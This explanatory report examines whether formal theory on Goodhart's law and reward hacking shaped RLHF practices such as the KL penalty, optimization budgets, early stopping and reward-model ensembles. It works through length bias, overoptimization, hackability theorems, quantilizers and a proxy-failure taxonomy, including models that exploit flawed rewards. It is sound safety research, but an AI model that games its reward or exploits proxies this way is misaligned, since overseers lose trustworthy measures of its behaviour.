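# The influence of formal Goodhart and reward-hacking theory on RLHF design choices

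## What is being trained, and what would count as influence from theory?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training a language model on people's judgments of its outputs. People compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict which answer they will pick, and the language model then learns to produce answers that this network scores highly. RLHF is now one of several stages in what the RLHF Book, a textbook by Nathan Lambert, calls post-training, which is everything developers do to a model after its initial training on a large body of text. The other stages include imitation of example answers and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program such as a unit test checks the answer.

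The learned score is a stand-in for what people want, and a model trained too hard to maximize it gets worse. Developers therefore limit the training in several ways. Separate mathematical work has proved theorems about optimizing an imperfect measure. The theorems fit these limits well, but whether the theorems led developers to adopt the limits is a historical question, and the answer may differ from one limit to the next.

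### The three steps, in a summarizer

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained models at OpenAI to summarize Reddit posts. They first collected comparisons, in which hired labelers read a post and two summaries of it and chose the better summary. The team released a dataset of 64,832 of these comparisons.

Then they fitted a reward model, a network that takes a post $x$ and a summary $y$ and returns a single number $r(x,y)$. Training adjusts the numbers until the gap between two summaries predicts the labelers' choice:

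$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_0) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_0))}}$$

With a gap of one point, the model predicts that labelers will choose $y_1$ about 73 percent of the time, and with a gap of three points, about 95 percent.

The last step optimized the policy, which is the summarizer itself. The policy writes a summary, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm (PPO, proximal policy optimization) raises the probability of the word choices that led to good scores. Labelers preferred the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to the human-written ones 61 percent of the time, compared with 43 percent for a model ten times its size that had only imitated human summaries.

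But the reward model was biased towards length. The team had labelers make small edits that improved a summary. When the edits also made the summary shorter, other people preferred the edited version 76.4 percent of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 62.6 percent of the time. So the policies learned to write longer summaries. Some of the extra length was useful, since a longer summary can cover more of the post. Correcting for length reduced people's preference for the models' summaries over the human-written ones by only about five percentage points.

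Results on other tasks were worse. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, trained a question-answering model whose answers grew from 100 to 230 tokens on average (a token is a word or a piece of one). When they compared answers of similar length from before and after training, only 2 percent of the gain in reward remained. They then replaced the reward model with a reward based only on closeness to a target length. The resulting model beat the starting model in 56 percent of comparisons, against 58 percent for the model trained with the real reward model. Simulated annotators judged those comparisons and may also favour long answers, so the near-tie is weaker evidence than the 2 percent figure. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, still count a reward-model bias towards verbosity among the causes of needlessly long outputs.

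The reward model's score is the proxy reward, and the quality it stands in for is the true reward. Overoptimization occurs when training keeps raising the proxy reward after the true reward has begun to fall. Measuring this with people is expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, use a large fixed reward model in place of human judges. Its score, the gold reward, can be measured at any point while the policy trains against a smaller proxy model. Lambert's *Over Optimization* distinguishes overoptimization from overfitting, in which a model memorizes its training examples and does badly on new ones. An overoptimized model does earn more proxy reward, even on new prompts, but the proxy is a flawed measure of the true reward.

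### How far has the model moved?

Nearly every limit on this process relies on a measure of how much training has changed the policy. The usual one is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the reference model, which is a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$$

$\pi(y)$ is the probability that the policy produces output $y$, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$ is the probability that the reference model does. Suppose only two outputs are possible, a short summary and a long one. The reference model writes each half the time, and training shifts the policy to 90 percent long and 10 percent short. The divergence is $0.9\ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1\ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.529 - 0.161$, or about 0.37 nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms). A policy that always writes the long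 summary has a divergence of $\ln 2$, about 0.69 nats. The divergence gets large only when the policy favours outputs that were rare under the reference model. Always producing an output that the reference model produced one time in a thousand gives a divergence of 6.9 nats. Swapping the two models in the 90/10 example gives 0.51 nats instead of 0.37. Because the order matters, KL divergence is not a true distance, though practitioners often call it one.

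There are far too many possible outputs to sum over, so developers sample outputs from the policy, compute the log-probability of each one under both models, and average the differences (Lambert, *Lecture 10*). They watch this average during training, and a very large value usually means a bug or a broken model.

Developers can optimize against a reward model without reinforcement learning by using best-of-$n$ sampling, which means drawing $n$ outputs, scoring them all, and keeping the highest-scoring one. The model's parameters never change, but the selected outputs follow a different distribution from the model's original outputs. The standard formula for the KL divergence between the two distributions is $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, which gives 0.19 nats for $n=2$, about 5.9 for $n=1{,}000$, and about 10 for $n=60{,}000$, the largest value that Gao and colleagues tried. They also found that reinforcement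 learning produces far more KL divergence than best-of-$n$ for a comparable gain. KL divergence therefore gives some indication of how hard one method has optimized, but is of very little use for comparing two methods.

### Four ways of holding back

The KL penalty charges the policy for moving. Training maximizes the reward model's score minus a multiple of the log-ratio between the two models:

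$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \ln\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}$$

The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy under this objective multiplies each output's probability under the reference model by $e^{r/\beta}$, then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. If the long summary in the earlier example scores one point higher than the short one, the best policy with no penalty writes long summaries every time. With $\beta = 0.25$ it does so 98 percent of the time, and with $\beta = 1$ only 73 percent. This shift limits the damage if the extra point reflects a quirk of the reward model, but it sacrifices quality if the long summary really is better. The formula is the same in both cases because it uses the reward score whether or not that score reflects real quality.

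An optimization budget limits how far the policy is optimized, whereas the penalty only discourages divergence. The developer chooses in advance either $n$ for best-of-n or a KL divergence that the policy should reach but not exceed. In some experiments in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) adjusted $\beta$ during training so that the divergence settled near a target, which was 10 nats for cheerful text and 6 for vivid description. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, write the budget as a constraint, maximizing expected proxy reward subject to a divergence of at most $K$, and call some budget of this kind the "consensus recipe" against overoptimization.

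In early stopping, the developer checks the policy during training against a measure closer to the true reward, such as fresh human ratings or a second reward model trained on different comparisons. When the policy's score on that measure starts to fall, the developer ends the run or goes back to an earlier copy of the model. This method doesn't require the developer to fix a number beforehand.

A reward model ensemble changes the score itself. Several reward models rate each output, and the developer combines their ratings cautiously, for example by taking the lowest or by subtracting a penalty when they disagree. If three models score a rambling summary at 2.1, 1.8 and −0.4, the average is about 1.2 but the minimum is −0.4, so a policy trained on the minimum gains nothing from flaws that only two of the three models overrate. An ensemble doesn't help with errors that all its members share,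 and reward models trained on the same comparisons may well all overrate length.

These limits overlap, so people can later reuse an argument for one as an argument for another. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, the KL penalty had the same effect on the gold reward as early stopping, though they warn that this could depend heavily on the training settings. The limits are also not permanent. Lambert reports that several 2026 recipes for models that use tools have dropped the KL penalty entirely.

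### Which theory, and how much influence?

People use "Goodhart" loosely, which can make theory look more influential than it was. The law comes from a 1975 article on monetary policy, in which the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse once someone uses them for control. Its familiar wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," is an adage, as Gao and colleagues call it. It has no stated conditions and gives no quantities, so a developer cannot use it to choose between a $\beta$ of 0.02 and 0.2. An engineer who adds a KL penalty with Goodhart's law in mind is acting on a well-known warning rather than a theorem.

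This report examines the influence of formal Goodhart theory, meaning definitions, theorems and mathematical models with explicit assumptions. For example, Joar Skalse and colleagues defined in 2022 when a proxy is safe to optimize. According to Aouad and colleagues' summary, the condition is so restrictive that, except in trivial cases, the proxy and the true reward must rank policies identically.

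Other mathematics bears on RLHF but is not specifically about bad proxies. The best policy under a KL penalty, reference probability times $e^{r/\beta}$, is a standard object in optimal control. It also has the form of Bayesian inference, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. Both readings hold even when the reward is perfect. Ziegler and colleagues credit their KL constraint to earlier work on "KL-control" by Natasha Jaques and others, which is an influence from theory but not from theorems about Goodhart's law.

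Influence also comes in degrees. Researchers who study citations already sort them by purpose. *Does an LLM Need the Citation Sentence?* (2026) uses a common scheme with six purposes (background, motivation, uses, extension, comparison and future work), and *Citation Classification for Behavioral Analysis of a Scientific Field* (2016) separates citations that are essential to a paper's contribution from those that merely position it. Those schemes classify sentences in papers. For the relation between a formal result and a training practice, five levels are more useful:

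1. Developers adopted the practice because of the formal result. Without it they would have trained differently.
2. Developers cited the result when they adopted the practice, beside other reasons that might have been enough alone.
3. The practice already existed, and the result changed how developers measure it, tune it or decide to drop it.
4. The result explained afterwards why the practice works, and the practice carried on as before.
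5. Papers about the practice cite the result as background, and nothing in the method depends on it.

Singhal and colleagues provide a clear example of level 5. Their introduction cites Skalse's work for the term "reward hacking", and a theoretical paper by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell for the need to specify rewards correctly. When they later triple the KL coefficient, from 0.04 to 0.12, they rely on the intuition that a policy closer to the starting model should write answers closer to the starting length. Level 3 is easy to overlook because nothing new appears in the training recipe. Aouad and colleagues derive that a KL budget should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons behind the reward model, so that doubling the data justifies about 0.7 nats more. If a laboratory reset its budget for that reason, its practice would look the same from outside, even though theory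 had changed the budget. The order of the levels is therefore only a rough guide to importance, and a result at level 3 can matter more to finished models than one at level 2.

### What dates and citations can prove

Publication dates can rule out influence. Ziegler and colleagues published their KL penalty in 2019, so a theorem that first appeared in 2022 did not cause it. Dates are weaker evidence when the gap is short, because researchers talk and circulate drafts, and some work in the same offices as the people who train the models. When the theorem came first, the date shows only that influence was possible.

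A bare citation should count for little as evidence of influence. *Status drives how we cite* (Teplitskiy, Duede and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 9,380 authors across academic fields about 17,154 citations in their own papers, and the respondents said that 54 percent of the citations reflected little or no influence. That figure is an average over many disciplines, with the weak citations concentrated among little-cited papers, so it can't show whether a particular citation reflects influence. Authors also cite to persuade, whether or not the work shaped what they did, as *Do "bad" citations have "good" effects?* (2023) notes. A related problem in machine learning is that some papers blur explanation with speculation and use mathematics to impress rather than clarify, as *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018) describes. Citations can also miss influence, since a researcher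 may absorb an idea from a seminar and never cite it.

A reason stated in the methods section of the paper that introduces a practice is better evidence. Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for their KL term: it keeps the policy exploring instead of collapsing onto one kind of output, and keeps the summaries close to those the reward model saw in training. But even such reasons are written after the work is done, when the authors know what succeeded.

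Much of the relevant history is also private. The RLHF Book describes cutting-edge research as "often hidden within large technology companies", and the public record leans towards academics, developers of open models and a few early papers from OpenAI. Published explanations can be brief. When the developers of the Chinese model GLM-5 removed the KL penalty in 2026, the reason Lambert quotes from their report is "to accelerate RL improvement". Two laboratories could publish identical settings even if one took its coefficient from a theorem and the other copied it from an old script.

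## What do the formal results say, and what would they advise a developer to do?

Few theorems about imperfect objectives contain a coefficient that a laboratory could use. Between 2016 and 2022, researchers published five general results that an RLHF developer could have consulted. Two give a formula for how hard to optimize, under assumptions that are difficult to check for a language model. The other three describe how optimization goes wrong but give no quantities. The latest and most general result concerns whether a proxy can be safe at all.

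### When can optimizing a proxy do no harm?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, looked for proxies that stay safe whatever route training takes. Write $J_1(\pi)$ for the average true reward that a policy $\pi$ earns and $J_2(\pi)$ for its average proxy reward. The two rewards are hackable on a set of policies if the set contains some $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

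$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

If no such pair exists, the rewards are unhackable. Ties are allowed, so a proxy may give equal scores to two policies that the true reward separates. The definition is deliberately strict. It assumes nothing about which policies a training run will pass through, because reinforcement learning often stops short of the best policy or jumps suddenly to a new behaviour.

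Take a summarizer that can follow one of four policies, each of which always writes the same kind of summary:

| Policy | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Terse | 1 | 1 |
| Clear | 2 | 4 |
| Thorough | 3 | 5 |
| Padded | 4 | 2 |

Among the first three policies, every move that raises the proxy also raises the true reward. Adding the padded policy makes the pair of rewards hackable, because moving from thorough to padded raises the proxy from 3 to 4 but cuts the true reward from 5 to 2.

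Dropping the padded policy again does not restore safety if the summarizer can mix the others. A language model is a stochastic policy, meaning it chooses among outputs with certain probabilities. Suppose it writes a terse summary 40 percent of the time and a thorough one 60 percent. Its average proxy reward is 2.2 and its average true reward is 3.4, compared with 2 and 4 for the clear policy. The mixture therefore has a higher proxy reward but a lower true reward than the clear policy, even though the two rewards have a correlation of 0.96 across the three remaining policies.

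Almost any pair of rewards is hackable. Skalse and colleagues proved that if a set of policies has some volume (formally, if it contains an open set), then two rewards are unhackable on it only if they rank all its policies identically or at least one of them is constant. This result covers the set of all stochastic policies. It also covers the policies that come close to the maximum proxy reward and the policies that are nearly deterministic, so restricting training to either of these smaller sets doesn't avoid the problem.

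The reason is geometric. Each policy can be represented as a point whose coordinates are the probabilities of the different outputs. In a task with many steps, the coordinates instead count how often the policy takes each action in each state. Average reward is a weighted sum of the coordinates, so it rises fastest in the same direction at every point. This direction is the unit vector $u_1$ for the true reward and $u_2$ for the proxy, with an angle $\theta$ between them. A small step along $u_2 - u_1$ raises the proxy in proportion to $1-\cos\theta$ and lowers the true reward in proportion to the same quantity. Only $\theta = 0$ prevents this, and then the two rewards rank every policy the same way. In the three-policy example, the angle is about 16 degrees. Volume matters because it guarantees room to take the step.

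The result reverses for a finite list of policies. For any true reward and any finite list with at least two policies that behave differently, some non-constant proxy is unhackable but does not rank the policies exactly as the true reward does. The proof gradually changes the true reward until two policies tie, just before they would swap places. The altered reward then never reverses the original's ranking of any two policies. In the example, a proxy that scores the three honest policies 1, 4.5 and 4.5 would meet these conditions.

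The theorem gives no reason to set a KL budget. If the reference model gives every output some probability, the set of policies within 0.1 nats of it still has volume, so an imperfect proxy is hackable within that budget, as it is within 100 nats. A smaller budget reduces how much true reward the policy can lose, but the definition of hackability doesn't depend on the size of the loss. A safe proxy can exist when the developer is choosing from a finite list, such as a few saved copies of a model or a few values of $n$ in best-of-$n$, but the developer has no way of knowing whether the reward model is one.

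Skalse and colleagues concluded that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable. Preventing hacking in practice therefore requires limiting the available policies, limiting optimization, or replacing reward optimization with something like imitation. They recommended training against a learned reward only in a controlled setting and validating the resulting policy before deployment. They gave no number, and they acknowledged that a hackable reward is far from guaranteed to be hacked. A proxy can count as hackable because some policy has low proxy reward but high true reward, even if training would never find that policy. Their example is a dishwashing robot that happens to solve climate change. They also cited RLHF practice as evidence about how far their result applied, writing that reward hacking "has usually been avoidable in practice" and referring to the OpenAI summarizer of Stiennon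 and colleagues.

In 2024, Laidlaw and colleagues proposed a later definition that is closer to how developers work, and *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates it. It applies only to proxies that correlate with the true reward, and it counts a proxy as hackable if the policy that maximizes it earns less true reward than the reference policy. If the reference policy picks equally among all four kinds of summary, it earns an average true reward of 3. The padded policy maximizes the proxy but earns a true reward of only 2, so the proxy is hackable. Without the padded policy, the thorough policy maximizes the proxy and earns 5 against a reference average of 3.3, so the proxy is not hackable despite the small disagreement over mixtures.

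### How much can a proxy cost if it leaves something out?

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021; first appeared in 2020) studied the size of the loss. In its model, a person cares about $L$ attributes of the world, but the machine's proxy covers only $J<L$ of them. More of any attribute is better, but resources are limited, so raising one eventually means lowering another. The machine improves the proxy step by step until it can't improve it any further.

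Their example is a content feed with four attributes: ad revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being. The person's utility is the sum of the four, and because attention and screen space are limited, the squares of the four can add up to at most 100. The proxy counts only revenue and quality. Suppose the feed starts with 1 each for those two and 7 each for diversity and well-being, for a utility of 16. Shifting resources towards revenue and quality raises utility at first, up to a maximum of 20 when all four are at 5. The proxy can keep rising until revenue and quality are each about 7.1 and the other two are at zero, but by then utility has fallen to about 14.1, lower than at the start.

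The main theorem gives two conditions under which fully optimizing a proxy drives utility below any given level, however low, whichever attributes the proxy includes and whatever algorithm the machine uses. First, for any level of utility, the achievable states at or above that level must form a compact set. Loosely, this means that pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. Given some technical assumptions, the first condition holds if returns diminish so that the value of one more unit of an attribute, relative to the resources it uses, shrinks towards zero as the attribute grows.

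The paper offers two remedies. The first is to require the machine to hold every omitted attribute at its starting value, so that gains in the proxy become gains in utility. The second is for the person to keep intervening, by replacing the proxy at regular intervals or switching the machine off. Intervening alone guarantees nothing, because a machine that destroys an omitted attribute for a tiny gain does harm immediately, and the best worst-case plan is to switch it off at once. If the machine wastes nothing and lowers omitted attributes only to raise the ones in the proxy, a proxy made of the attributes that currently matter most is safe within some neighbourhood of the present state, and the person can take a series of such steps. Combining both remedies leads to the best achievable state.

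For RLHF, the first remedy would be something like a KL penalty, since a developer who can't list what the reward model misses can at least discourage change in general. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell mention a 2017 proposal of nearly this form by Armstrong and Levinstein, which penalizes divergence between the world's likely states with and without the machine. The second remedy corresponds to collecting new comparisons on the current policy's outputs and retraining the reward model. Neither remedy yields a value for $\beta$ or a retraining schedule. The size of the safe neighbourhood depends on the person's true utility, and a developer who knew that would not need a proxy. The paper's formal model also fits RLHF imperfectly, because people compare whole answers and nobody deliberately leaves attributes out. The closest match to an omitted attribute is a quality that labelers can't see, such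 as whether an unfamiliar claim is true.

### Choosing at random among the good options

The oldest of the five results does come with a number. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, proposed the quantilizer in a 2016 workshop paper, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) announced and summarized. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution over actions, such as the actions a person might take, weighted by likelihood. It ranks the actions by the proxy, keeps the top fraction $q$ of the distribution, and picks at random from what remains.

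Suppose the base distribution gives action $a$ probability $\gamma(a)$. The quantilizer gives it $\gamma(a)/q$ if it is in the top fraction and zero otherwise. For any harm $c(a)$ that is never negative,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{quantilizer}}[c] = \sum_{a \in \text{top } q} \frac{\gamma(a)}{q}\,c(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a \gamma(a)\,c(a) = \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_\gamma[c].$$

With $q = 0.1$ the expected harm is at most ten times that of the base distribution, and with $q = 0.01$ at most a hundred times. If a reference model gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 tries, a 0.1-quantilizer built on it does so at most once in 1,000. This bound holds even if the developer doesn't know which answers are dangerous. Taylor also proved that quantilizing is optimal among strategies whose expected harm is limited in this way.

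So a developer can calculate $q$ by dividing the base rate of harm by the highest acceptable rate. The same calculation works for best-of-$n$, with $n$ in place of $1/q$, because an output can win only if it appears among the $n$ draws, so its probability is at most $n$ times what it was. A limit on KL divergence gives no such guarantee. Suppose training shifts 1 percent of the policy's probability onto a harmful output that the reference model produced once in a million tries, and leaves the other outputs in proportion. The divergence is only about 0.08 nats, but the harmful output is 10,000 times more frequent. *Rényi divergence as a secondary objective*, a post on the Alignment Forum, connects KL penalties and quantilization through the Rényi divergences, a range of measures of how far apart two distributions are. Penalizing one of them, the KL divergence, leads to the familiar KL-penalized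 policy. Penalizing the measure at the far end of the range, which depends only on the largest ratio between the two distributions, leads to a quantilizer.

The guarantee has weak points, some of which MIRI acknowledged. It is only as good as the base distribution. Quantilizers also do badly in repeated games, and the factors multiply when harm requires a sequence of actions, so ten choices in a row at $q=0.1$ allow a factor of ten billion. In RLHF, the guarantee would therefore be much weaker if the developer quantilized single tokens rather than whole answers. The setting also assumes that whatever the proxy leaves out can only do harm, which *When to use quantilization*, a LessWrong post, states explicitly.

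Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, applied Taylor's idea to agents whose reward signal is sometimes wrong. They measured failure by regret, which is how much less true reward an agent gets than one that knows the true rewards. Without assumptions about the errors, no agent can do well, because for every world in which the observed rewards are correct there is another with the same observations and the opposite true rewards. A strategy that succeeds in one fails in the other. For example, a robot that receives the highest reward for standing in the shower can't tell whether the faulty sensor is in the shower or the kitchen.

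Their preferred remedy is better data. If at most $k$ situations distort what the agent observes, it can learn a state's true reward by observing the state from more than $2k$ situations and taking a majority vote. A single observation is enough if it comes from a situation known to be safe, such as a careful human evaluation in the laboratory. This is sensible advice for anyone combining reward models, but to apply the $2k$ threshold, a developer would have to know how many of the models are wrong about the same answer.

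Where such cross-checking is impossible, they recommended quantilizing. Rewards run from 0 to 1, a fraction $c$ of the states is corrupt, and the agent picks at random among states with an observed reward of at least $\delta$. Suppose good states are common enough that at least a fraction $1-\delta$ of all states passes the threshold. Then the chance of picking a corrupt state is at most $c/(1-\delta)$, and the average true reward is at least

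$$\delta\left(1 - \frac{c}{1-\delta}\right).$$

The best threshold is $\delta = 1-\sqrt{c}$. If 0.1 percent of states are corrupt, the agent should accept anything above about 0.97, and its regret is at most about 0.06.

In the team's own experiment, the quantilizer did much better when good states were common. The experiment used a small grid world with one corrupt tile out of 25, for which the formula gives a threshold of 0.8. A standard learning algorithm settled on the corrupt tile, with an observed reward of about 0.92 and a true reward of 0.03 or less. When the grid had four tiles with real rewards, the quantilizer with a threshold of 0.8 earned a true reward of 0.77. When it had only one, the quantilizer earned 0.05 with that threshold and 0.38 with a threshold of 0.2. Softmax, which weights actions by the exponential of their estimated value, earned between 0.03 and 0.11. The KL-penalized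 policy uses the same exponential weighting. The grid had no reference model, so this result doesn't test the KL penalty, but it gives no reason to expect the quantilizer's guarantee to carry over.

### Different failures, different advice

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguished four ways a proxy can diverge from a goal. They gave simple models of each but proved no theorems and proposed no remedies. Garrabrant had proposed some remedies in an earlier post, *Goodhart Taxonomy*, but they conflict with each other.

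In the regressional effect, the proxy equals the goal plus random noise. Picking the highest score also picks favourable noise, so the chosen option is worse than its score suggests, though it is still the best choice. The post's advice is to keep choosing the option with the highest proxy value, and to use a second proxy with independent errors to get an unbiased estimate of that option's value. Developers do something similar when they score a policy with a reward model that it wasn't trained against. A developer who faced only this effect would have no reason to stop training early. Gao and colleagues later expressed the regressional case as an equation.

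The extremal effect is the one that gives developers a reason to limit optimization. Optimization pushes the system into situations unlike those in which anyone observed the proxy and the goal moving together. The post gives an example that works just like best-of-$n$. The proxy and the goal are two positively correlated normal variables, with the distribution cut off at some large distance from the centre, and the point with the highest proxy value is selected from many draws. At first, drawing more points improves both values. With enough draws, though, the selected point lies near the edge, where the proxy is as large as the boundary permits and the goal is back to zero. The post recommends regularization (which in RLHF would include a KL penalty), quantilization and, in general, aiming for a proxy value that is high but not too high, though it gives no formula for "too high". *Embedded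 Agency* (2019) compares the difference between the two effects to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation, and considers the extremal effect harder to anticipate because the behaviour changes sharply.

The causal effect arises when someone raises the proxy by means other than advancing the goal. Gao and colleagues give length bias as a possible example. If informative answers tend to be long, a reward model may learn to reward length itself. They expected this effect to look much like the regressional one in their experiments. The post recommends selecting among naturally occurring options, or checking that the proxy causes the goal before acting on the proxy. In the adversarial effect, another agent with its own aims exploits the proxy. The post suggests little beyond keeping the proxy secret. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to attempt this kind of exploitation,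 and warned that their scaling laws might break down once models could.

A developer therefore has to know which effect is at work before the taxonomy is any use, and a graph of proxy reward alone won't reveal it. More recent work makes part of that diagnosis mathematical. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved that the outcome depends on the tail of the error, that is, on how often very large gaps between proxy and goal occur. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, dropped the assumption that the error is independent of the goal. They write the proxy as $M = G + \xi$, where $G$ is the goal and $\xi$ the error, and represent optimization by considering only cases with $M$ above a threshold $m$, then raising $m$. They distinguish four outcomes:

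- With no Goodhart effect, the proxy stays correlated with the goal, and the average goal rises to its maximum.
- In the benign case the correlation fades to zero, but the average goal still rises to its maximum.
- In the weak case the average goal stays below some limit short of its maximum.
- In the strong case the average goal falls to its minimum.

If $G$ and $\xi$ are both normal and the goal varies more than the error, the effect is benign. With variances of 2 and 1 and no correlation between them, outputs that score above a high threshold $m$ have an average true value of about $\tfrac{2}{3}m$. This average keeps growing with $m$, even though the correlation between proxy and goal among those outputs roughly halves each time $m$ doubles. In this case, if the reward model's scores no longer match people's judgments of the very best answers, that alone doesn't give a developer a reason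 to stop optimizing.

In the paper's strong case, large values of the goal are exponentially rare, while large errors are much less rare and fall off as a power $1/x^b$. The error also tends to be large when the goal is small. Extreme scores then come almost entirely from error, and the average goal value shrinks in proportion to $1/m^{b-1}$, where $m$ is the score threshold. With $b=3$, doubling the threshold divides the average by four. Oddly, a larger $b$ makes the goal fall faster, even though it means fewer extreme errors. This effect depends on how the goal and error are linked in this example, and it is a good reason not to treat thin tails as proof of safety.

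Majka and El-Mhamdi suggest combining several proxies and measuring in practice how often large errors occur. The constants in their formulas describe how proxy and goal behave together at extreme scores, where human judgments are scarce.

### The dates beside the practices

| Year | Formal result | Practice |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Taylor's quantilizers | |
| 2017 | Everitt and colleagues on corrupted rewards | Early experiments with human comparisons average several learned rewards |
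| 2018 | Manheim and Garrabrant's four effects | |
| 2019 | | Ziegler and colleagues use a KL penalty and a target KL |
| 2020 | Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell on omitted attributes | Stiennon and colleagues use a KL penalty in their summarizer |
| 2022 | Skalse and colleagues on hackability (September) | Gao and colleagues measure best-of-n and compare the KL penalty with early stopping (October) |
| 2025 | Majka and El-Mhamdi on strong, weak and benign effects | |

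The practices in the 2022 row are older than the measurements. Developers were already using best-of-$n$, and early stopping had been a standard guard against overfitting for decades before RLHF. None of these results could be the source of early stopping, though one could have led developers to use it when optimizing a flawed reward.

The papers by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell and by Skalse and colleagues appeared too late to be the source of the KL penalty. Taylor's paper, the paper by Everitt and colleagues, and the taxonomy are early enough, and the taxonomy's advice on the extremal effect comes closest to recommending such a penalty. The case of ensembles is harder to judge, because the majority-vote theorem dates from the same year as the experiments that averaged learned rewards.

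## Where did the KL penalty come from?

Control theorists were penalizing KL divergence years before anyone trained a language model on human comparisons. Researchers later used the penalty to train a melody generator, then carried it over to a chatbot and from there to OpenAI's first RLHF models. Their stated reasons for using it changed along the way.

### A price for interfering

Control theory is about steering a system, such as a robot arm, towards a goal at the lowest total cost. The standard method computes the future cost of every state the system could reach, which is hopeless when there are too many states. In 2006 Emanuel Todorov introduced a class of problems with a shortcut. The system has some natural behaviour $p$ when nobody steers it, and the controller pays for changing that behaviour. In the notation of *Latent Kullback Leibler Control for Continuous-State Systems using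 Probabilistic Graphical Models* (2014), the cost of imposing behaviour $u$ in state $x$ is

$$\ell(x,u) = \alpha\, q(x) + \mathrm{KL}\big(u(\cdot|x)\,\|\,p(\cdot|x)\big),$$

where $q(x)$ is the cost of being in that state and $\alpha$ sets its weight. Kappen, Gómez and Opper (2009), in *Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem*, showed that solving such a problem amounts to statistical inference, for which good approximate methods already existed. One of their test problems was stacking blocks, where the natural behaviour was to shift blocks at random between neighbouring positions.

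The KL term in this work represents effort and makes the calculation manageable. The state costs are part of the problem statement, so there is no reason to doubt them. A Goodhart argument therefore doesn't apply to this theory, because it needs a measure that might be wrong.

### Melodies and molecules

Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016), in *Sequence Tutor*, applied KL control to neural networks that generate sequences. They first trained a network on 30,000 songs to predict the next note of a melody. Its own melodies wandered, and 63 percent of the notes belonged to some excessively repeated run. The team then wrote a reward based on rules from a composition textbook, such as staying in key and resolving leaps, and trained the network to maximize

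$$\mathbb{E}_{q}[r]/c - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p).$$

Here $q$ is the network in training and $p$ is a frozen copy of the original. Multiplying through by $c$ gives $r - c\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ on average, which is the RLHF objective with $c$ in place of $\beta$.

The penalty was mainly meant to preserve what the network had learned from real songs and to keep its output varied. Earlier methods had let reinforcement learning overwrite the original model. But Jaques and colleagues also warned that hand-written rewards often "cannot be fully trusted", and described their music rules as an incomplete measure of success. This concern is close to Goodhart's law, though they didn't mention it.

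With the penalty, repetition fell to almost nothing. A version trained only on the rules played notes to which the original network gave, on average, about the same probability as random picks from the 38 options. Listeners preferred the penalized models' melodies to the original network's. The listening study did not include the rules-only version, so it shows that the tuning helped but not how much the penalty contributed. The team chose $c = 0.5$ because they thought it produced the best-sounding melodies.

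A second experiment generated molecules, written as strings of characters, with a reward for chemical validity and several drug-like properties. The model could exploit this reward by repeatedly producing the one-letter molecule "N" or a long chain of carbon atoms. The team added penalties for these strings to the reward, but the final model still favoured simple, carbon-rich molecules. Its average score on one measure of drug-likeness fell from 0.68 to 0.42 even though the reward included that measure. The team attributed this partly to the original model, which already assigned carbon a high probability. A KL penalty does little to prevent an exploit that the reference model already produces often.

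The references include Todorov, Kappen and other control theorists, but no formal work on Goodhart's law. They also don't include Taylor's paper on quantilizers, which was published the same year.

### Overestimated values in a chatbot

Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019), in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, used the same penalty for a different problem, which was how to improve a chatbot using 14,232 recorded pairs of user messages and replies, without letting it talk to anyone during training. The reward combined signs that a user was enjoying the conversation, such as positive sentiment, laughter and long replies, with a bonus to the chatbot for asking questions.

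Their algorithm, Q-learning, estimates the total future reward that follows from choosing a word $a$ in situation $s$. Training moves each estimate towards the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best next choice:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a').$$

The trouble comes from taking the maximum of the estimated values of the 20,000 words the chatbot chose among. Suppose every word is really worth 1, and the estimates have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 0.5. The highest estimate will be about 3, so the algorithm treats a situation worth 1 as if it were worth 3. With the team's discount of $\gamma = 0.5$, half of that error passes into the estimate for the previous word.

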